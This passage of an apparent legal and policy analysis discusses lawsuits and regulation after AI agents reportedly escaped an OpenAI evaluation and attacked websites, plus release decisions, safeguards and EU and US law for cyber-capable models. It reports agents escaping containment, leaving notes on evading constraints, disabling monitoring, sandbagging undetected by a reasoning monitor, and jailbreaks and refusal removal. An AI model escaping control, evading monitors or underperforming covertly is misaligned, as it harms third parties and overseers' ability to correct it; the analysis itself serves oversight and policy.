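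About 700 agents took part in the attack and carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of California's court filing. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in June, but the company let the tests continue.

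This was internal use, and OpenAI had not released the more capable model to anyone. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general nonetheless described the incident as if it were a release, writing to Altman that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). That wording blurs an important difference, because a developer that releases a model chooses to let outsiders use it, while OpenAI meant to contain these agents and failed.

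The incident still matters for deciding who is responsible when a developer runs a dangerous capability without safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the refusals for a test, but it then depended entirely on containment and monitoring, so those had to be much better than they would for a model that refuses. People outside the company also bore the consequences, as they would after a careless release. OpenAI can't blame a customer for misusing the product, because it ran the agents itself. This makes causation simpler than in any of the suits over ChatGPT.

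The 15 attorneys general argued that OpenAI had plenty of warning. Citing news reports, they wrote that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. They also cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with several fast evaluations running at once. The reports relied partly on unnamed sources, so a court would need the underlying records.

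In their letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect employees who reported problems. They also told the company to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. A company that destroys documents after receiving a letter like this risks sanctions if a lawsuit follows, even though the letter isn't a court order. Six of the 15 states sued in October, and Florida had already sued.

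The demand to stop testing would create risks if OpenAI obeyed it for long, because a developer that doesn't test a model for hacking ability may release it without knowing what it can do. The attorneys general were right to make the demand conditional, since the containment was poor and needs to be improved.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. The California Department of Justice argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could find new security holes and behave deceptively. The company had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

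California's strongest evidence that the attack was foreseeable comes from the weeks before it, when there were signs that agents had already left the test environment. Unlike a general warning that AI might one day hack computers, those signs show that this particular environment was unsafe. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but California says the company has refused to provide the details needed to judge how important this is. The figure could include both agents that opened a web page they weren't supposed to see and agents that broke into a health database, which would be much more serious. Any incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would help to prove that it should have expected the attack, while those it discovered afterwards would mainly show that the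 problem was widespread.

Some of the incidents were serious. California alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, it is a poor response to questions about more than 80 incidents. In OpenAI's defence, Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving his September subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to agree on which documents to hand over. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the documents, because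 a judge can now supervise the exchange of evidence.

California also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. These assurances would less obviously matter to an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber than a promise about teenagers' safety would. They would matter more to a business deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its computers.

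The state wants an injunction that would change OpenAI's practices, an order to give up profits from the unlawful conduct, and abatement, which would require OpenAI to remove the danger. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire. The total could be trivial or enormous depending on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them.

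The penalty could be far larger if a court counted each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for what it said about its tests than for the tests themselves. Any penalty against the OpenAI Foundation would also be awkward, because the money would come from a charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect.

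### SB 53 and the 2025 agreement

The caption of California's complaint, which lists the laws the state is suing under, names neither SB 53 nor the agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta in October 2025, though both seem relevant. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and California alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring that its *Preparedness Framework* called for. The maximum fine for one breach of SB 53 equals the penalty for 400 violations of the UCL.

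The state may have left SB 53 out of the caption because of the dispute over which of OpenAI's two frameworks counts, since the company could argue that the state is enforcing the wrong one. A UCL claim avoids that argument, and the state can still cite a breach of SB 53 later.

When Bonta announced the 2025 agreement, he said the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later, he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If OpenAI's directors did that, they broke their promise to consider only the mission in safety decisions. But Bonta would have to prove what the directors were thinking,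 and the agreement doesn't provide for fines. For a nuisance claim, he only needs to show that OpenAI's conduct was unreasonably dangerous.

### Whether the state is singling out OpenAI

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He added that the company would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

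In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and entered an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites two similar incidents involving Anthropic, in which one of the company's models submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and its Claude model got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

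OpenAI is right that the problem isn't unique to it, but this is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's argument may even help the state, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

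The argument works better as a criticism of policy, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run the same tests with the same weaknesses. But Bonta had a reason to start with OpenAI, because its agents carried out the largest known attack.

Public Citizen and its allies are suing five developers at once, but they may not have the right to sue. Since 2004, a private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, but that money spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

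That ruling gives the four groups a plausible route to standing. But a group founded to campaign on AI safety would have spent its money on AI safety anyway, so it needs to point to particular work it did because of a particular company's conduct, such as helping schools respond to an attack. The groups will find this harder in their claims against Google, Meta and SpaceX unless they can cite comparable incidents at those companies. They also have good reason to prefer a state court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't create standing in federal court just by spending money to oppose a policy.

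If the groups get past this obstacle, they can ask for an injunction but not for civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can obtain under the UCL. The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". These warnings show that the developers take the danger seriously, but they are less helpful to a judge, who would have to decide what each company must do differently.

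### Whether a dangerous test is a public nuisance

To win on public nuisance, California must show an unreasonable interference with a public right. Traditional examples include blocking a highway or polluting a river. OpenAI can argue that its agents interfered only with private rights, because they attacked computers belonging to particular owners, and that Hugging Face can bring its own claim for the damage.

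California argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be the next target. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Old case law gives this position some support. In *Cheatham v. Shearon* (1851), Tennessee's highest court treated a gunpowder store in a populated part of Nashville as a nuisance because of the harm an explosion could cause. Agents that can break into well-defended computers are a reasonable comparison, provided the state can show that they are still likely to escape.

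The modern cases are mostly about products, and the results are mixed. California won against lead paint makers in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and sale of a legal product. A California judge also ruled against several local governments in an opioid case that year, but a federal judge in San Francisco found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable in 2022.

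The objection about control is much weaker against California's suit, because OpenAI started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, ran them on computers it was responsible for, and could have stopped them. It never sold them, so Bonta's case looks more like the gunpowder store case than the opioid or paint cases.

Florida's nuisance claim is harder to defend. It concerns a legal product that millions of people use, and the alleged harms include violence by users, addiction and declining critical thinking. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance claim against gun manufacturers as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI could make the same argument about chatbots. Florida's best reply is that OpenAI still runs ChatGPT and can change its behaviour for every user at once, whereas a gun maker can't alter a gun after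 selling it. That reply wouldn't work against a developer that had published open weights.

Even a state that wins has to propose a workable remedy. A judge could order OpenAI to have outsiders check the test environment before each dangerous evaluation, or to have someone monitor the test who can shut it down. Both orders are specific enough for an expert to verify compliance. An order simply to make AI safe would be almost impossible to enforce, and Florida's broad list of harms would make such an order more likely.

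### When safety statements become evidence

The states present OpenAI's promises as false advertising and its warnings about AI as proof that it knew the danger. California also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research from a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

These complaints could discourage companies from being open. A lawyer who reads them might advise a developer to make fewer promises, issue fewer warnings and keep research on its own failures private. Losing the research would do the most harm, because other labs can use it to fix the same weaknesses. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its agents could switch off their monitoring, and the public is better off because it did.

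The risk is smaller for advertising. Companies have faced penalties for false safety claims for decades and still advertise. OpenAI could replace "safe by default" with a description of what ChatGPT blocks for teenagers and how often the filter fails in tests. That would be less catchy, but it would tell parents more and be easier to defend in court. SB 53's disclosure rules also limit how much the largest developers can withhold.

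Courts can reduce the harm by treating false advertising differently from self-reported failures. They should penalize a company that advertises a protection it doesn't have. When a company promptly reports its own failure, a judge can use the report to decide what needs fixing without increasing the penalty. Otherwise a developer that says nothing about safety would find it easier to defend against a deception claim than one that explains its problems honestly. Silence gives a developer no such advantage against a nuisance claim if its agents break into somebody's computers.

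## Three ways of releasing models with dangerous cyber skills

California's suit over Hugging Face concerns models that escaped from a test, but developers also have to decide whom to give such models to. Withholding a model from attackers can also keep it from engineers who would use the same skills to find and fix security holes. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Developers that publish a model's weights give up control over who uses it and how.

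### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

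The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking tasks, which were tasks no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result didn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a large, well-defended one, but it was a good reason for caution.

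Anthropic's leadership chose to restrict access to the model. No published rule required this, and the company said that its own Responsible Scaling Policy did not either. A different chief executive could therefore have released the model to everyone without breaking a promise, and outsiders could only have criticized the release as unwise. SB 53 required a transparency report for the model but did not regulate who should get access.

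How well restricted access works depends on how well the lab controls logins. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, a group on the chat service Discord reached Anthropic's model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so more defenders could use the model, but more accounts could leak. Still, Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled, so it could close a compromised account.

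The main objection to holding a model back is that a competitor will soon release something similar, as happened with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that spring, with safeguards, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute found it about as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The institute thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which makes it hard for any one company to keep them scarce.

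This weakens the case for a permanent restriction, but a short head start is still useful if defenders spend it fixing widely used software. The argument about competitors is also too broad, since a developer could use it to justify almost any release.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, dates the announcement to 30 November.

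The release pause is close to what critics of rushed launches have asked for, since it requires safeguards to be ready before the product is. But Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough. If it resumed releases in February with slightly better filters, an outsider would have trouble showing that it had broken its word. The pause also covers only the release of new models, so existing ones stay on sale and Anthropic can still use new ones internally. OpenAI's loss of control in testing showed that a model can do damage before it is released.

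Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow the whole field, but it is less relevant to the release pause, which can protect people from one company's models even if the rest of the field continues.

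### What OpenAI's framework requires at Critical

OpenAI had a written rule for a model like Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

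OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse ready before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them ready during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and that it was pausing internal work that fell short of its new security controls. Eleven days later, it reported that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI had already stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also delayed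 a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI "specified" the Critical standard. The company can argue that it set out stricter controls on the day it first suspected the model was Critical, and that it didn't confirm the rating until 1 September. Critics can reply that on 18 August it was still working out its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that day that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

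OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The April 2025 version, apparently still in force when Astra launched, describes the High standard in some detail but leaves the Critical one for later, so outsiders had nothing to compare Astra's safeguards with. OpenAI did slow down, and says that doing so was expensive, so it probably honoured the purpose of the rule, but it is less clear that it followed the wording. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could reasonably ask for the document that specified the Critical standard and check its date.

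### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

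Other results were less dramatic. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected it had memorised some of them in training. It scored 31.5 per cent on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

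OpenAI could have used Irregular's results as an excuse to rate the model lower. It chose the higher rating, which brought stricter duties and a delay. This was an improvement on February, when it interpreted the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy in its own favour.

### Astra's safeguards

OpenAI combined several protections. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 got through, so refusals alone would be inadequate. Filters therefore scan every conversation. A fast classifier checks for cyber or biological content and sends anything suspicious to a slower model, which can block the answer. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals, and OpenAI can suspend them.

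A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour by the model itself, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor runs alongside the model without approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also says that for some requests from outside software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the task automatically.

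Four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards and had more information than an ordinary user would about why their attempts failed. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found some new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it added protections against them. These results look much better than those for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the tests differed and OpenAI set the criteria.

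The most worrying result came when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught this less than 11 per cent of the time, whereas it caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried this covertly. OpenAI needs both accurate tests and a working monitor to know whether a release is safe.

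The Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a long account of the reasoning but withheld part of the internal safeguards report because it might help attackers. That reason is sensible, but outsiders have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

### What the UK test measured

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical, in mid-November. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported both models' results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

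*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

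The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the test measured what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets customers do with them. A ChatGPT subscriber who asked for the same attack would face refusals, filters and account checks. The 12 successes out of 12 don't show how often those protections fail. To measure that, testers have to leave them on and see how much work it takes to get past them. The simulation also had no security team trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

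The result is still relevant to the release decision because it shows what the model could do without its safeguards. A filter that fails once in a thousand determined attempts may be adequate for a model that writes clumsy malware, but it is much less reassuring when a single failure could give someone control of a company's network for the price of a dinner. The result also applies fairly directly to anyone who has the model without its safeguards, including OpenAI's own testers and anyone who steals a copy.

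### Who gets the strongest tools

Astra's public safeguards also hinder defenders. An engineer often has to build a small working attack to show that a flaw is real, and the standard version of Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of such requests in OpenAI's tests. For approved users of a programme called Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92 per cent. Its completion rate for red-teaming tasks, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent.

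OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's than it first appears. The public can use Astra for most things, but each company decides who gets the full cyber skills. These tiers are a good compromise in principle, since a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger shouldn't get the same access. OpenAI requires individual members to use extra account security for Daybreak Blue, which is a sensible precaution after what happened with Mythos Preview.

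The trouble is that companies selling protection also choose who gets it first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name those organisations. Large firms with security departments will get approval more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that millions of computers depend on. Governments attack networks as well as defending them, so giving one of them early access is not purely defensive.

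OpenAI and Anthropic may still have chosen well, but a defender they turn away has no obvious way to appeal. The companies could help by publishing their criteria for access, reporting how many applicants they reject, and letting someone independent review refusals. None of these steps would give attackers anything useful.

### Open weights

Open weights solve the access problem by giving everyone the same model. Researchers can examine it without permission, and a bank can run it on its own computers without sending private code to an American company. Customers keep it even if the developer changes its prices, goes bankrupt or falls out with their government. These benefits are considerable, especially outside the United States, and for most models they probably outweigh the danger.

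DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model released in May 2025, was one of the most capable open-weight models of its time, though far weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview or Astra. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them itself for an evaluation published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

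The evaluation had a political side, as the US commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Openness doesn't make such a gap inevitable, because a developer can train an open model to refuse more reliably, though it can't make the refusals last.

Most of Astra's protections run on OpenAI's computers, so they would not come with a downloaded copy. Refusal training would come with it, but anyone who has the file can change that training. The developer also can't see how people use their copies. If it finds a serious problem, it can publish a safer version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it can't delete the copies people already have or make anyone update them.

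A developer should therefore judge an open release as if the safeguards were already gone. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. Astra would fail it, since OpenAI rates the model Critical and relies on safeguards to make the release acceptable.

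The argument that competitors will release anyway is particularly risky as a reason to publish model weights. A developer that publishes because it expects someone else to do so next month makes the danger permanent, and the other release may never come. A developer that hosts its model can tighten the filters the next day if the argument turns out to be wrong.

### Who answers for a modified model

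Suppose someone downloads an open model, removes its refusals and posts the result online, and a criminal uses that version to attack a hospital. The criminal is plainly responsible. The person who modified the model may be too, especially if they advertised it to hackers, but they may be anonymous and probably couldn't afford to compensate the hospital.

The original developer will say that it published a different model. In California, a manufacturer can escape strict liability for a product that someone later altered, but only if the alteration was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers know that people remove refusals from models, so this defence looks weak. DeepSeek's licence for R1-0528 lets anyone modify the model and disclaims responsibility for the results, but the hospital never agreed to it.

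The hospital would still have a difficult case. It would have to persuade a court that a free file is a product, that the developer should pay for a stranger's deliberate crime, and that the attacker couldn't have done the same damage with another model. Even if it won, it might be unable to collect money from a company with few assets in the United States.

SB 53 fills little of this gap. DeepSeek trained R1-0528 with far less compute than the act's threshold, and the act's fines apply only to large developers, which excludes nearly everyone who modifies a model at home. A company that hosts a modified model for paying customers is a more practical target for a lawsuit. It can add filters, keep records and shut down accounts, which is control the original developer gave up.

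It would be unfair to blame the original developer for everything strangers do with its model. But the developer chose to publish it, a decision nobody else could make or reverse. The developer should have to show that it tested the model on the assumption that someone would remove the safeguards, and that the remaining danger was acceptable.

### Could anyone outside have forced a different choice?

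No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to get approval before these releases. California's attorney general could have sought a penalty if OpenAI had broken its framework, or an injunction if he thought the launch was unlawful. But OpenAI first warned about Astra less than four weeks before the launch, and a court would have struggled to understand the evidence in that time, let alone rule on it.

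OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have stopped the launch, but the 2025 agreement behind that power doesn't let the attorney general decide on the release himself.

The federal government may have more power in practice than the statutes suggest. Dutch blogger Vonk mentions in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026) that the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. If that is right, the government could act against a hosted model even without a licensing law. The product line evidently continued, because Vonk wrote his September post with Fable 5.1.

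The same power would have achieved much less against R1-0528. American officials could have banned it from government computers or pressed American websites to remove it. Only the Chinese authorities could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing it, and even they couldn't have withdrawn it once it was online.

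## Laws that can stop a release

The European Union's AI Act lets an authority restrict a frontier model before it has harmed anyone. China requires a company to get clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. The United States has neither rule, although members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

A family suing over a chatbot must show that it caused a particular injury. A regulator deciding whether to hold back a model must instead estimate the danger before any injury has occurred, using test results, most of which the developer produced.

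If a regulator only has the power to block a release, a model goes on sale when the regulator does nothing, so an understaffed agency lets dangerous models through. A law that requires approval keeps models off the market until the agency acts, which delays harmless ones when the agency is understaffed.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a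 model while it is still in training.

The developer must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The act defines systemic risk more broadly than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, because it includes large-scale damage to public health or fundamental rights. But the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Widespread emotional dependence on a chatbot might qualify, but Grok's image editing probably would not, since much weaker software can undress people in photographs.

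### The code of practice

The act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework, generally bring in outside evaluators, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by launch, with a short extension in some cases. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

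The developer still decides what is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The code improves on SB 53 by giving a regulator a detailed private report, which the regulator can question. It also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model, compared with California's usual 15.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

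Signing the code is voluntary and gives no immunity, because the duties in the act apply either way. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model through its ordinary interface or its source code, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by warning of a specific danger.

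The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding documents, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to restrict it, so a developer can't wait out an investigation by staying silent, as companies sometimes could under the voluntary commitments.

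These powers are weaker than a licensing system, because a developer that has done its own assessment can launch without waiting for the Commission to reply. To prevent a launch, the Commission would have to learn about the danger, establish that it exists and act, all in the weeks between the last tests and the release. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, far fewer than OpenAI alone has working on safety.

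### Open weights under the AI Act

The act excuses developers of free, open-weight models from some paperwork if they also publish information about the model's design and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. This limit is sensible because a dangerous open model needs more scrutiny before release than a hosted one.

The computing threshold is a crude way to find such models. DeepSeek says that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the product of those two numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. To impose the stricter duties on R1-0528, the Commission would therefore have had to designate it individually.

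Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify someone else's model also take on a developer's duties if, as a rough test, their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes an open model dangerous this way will usually have no duties under these rules.

### Models still in testing

The act's first real test concerns models that escaped before release. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their models' break-ins during testing that summer. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor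 the use of their models.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law.

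The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers are still using for research before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the tests.

The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the act uses to mean planned trials outside a laboratory. An agent breaking into Hugging Face was not such a trial, because OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside. This is rather perverse, because a company that carefully planned a trial in the outside world would face more regulation than one whose agents got out by accident.

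Stanciuc gives the argument for the Commission that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text offers some support, since the duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

The wording gives the companies the better case for a model they never release, but a weaker one for a model already on sale. OpenAI's test involved two models, and if one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the European market by then, it is hard to see why the exclusion for unreleased models should cover it. Timing is a separate problem because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July and the power to fine began in August. The Commission could avoid this by examining how the companies run their tests now.

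The answer will affect other developers too. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers all such tests, the EU's main AI law would do less to regulate them than California's old public nuisance law.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had passed. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three that now has a Republican sponsor.

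All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them, and the main differences are these:

| Bill | Trigger for review | Standard | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development of advanced models; release needs no approval | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
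| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Regulator's approval | Independent organisations | Regulator can withhold approval |
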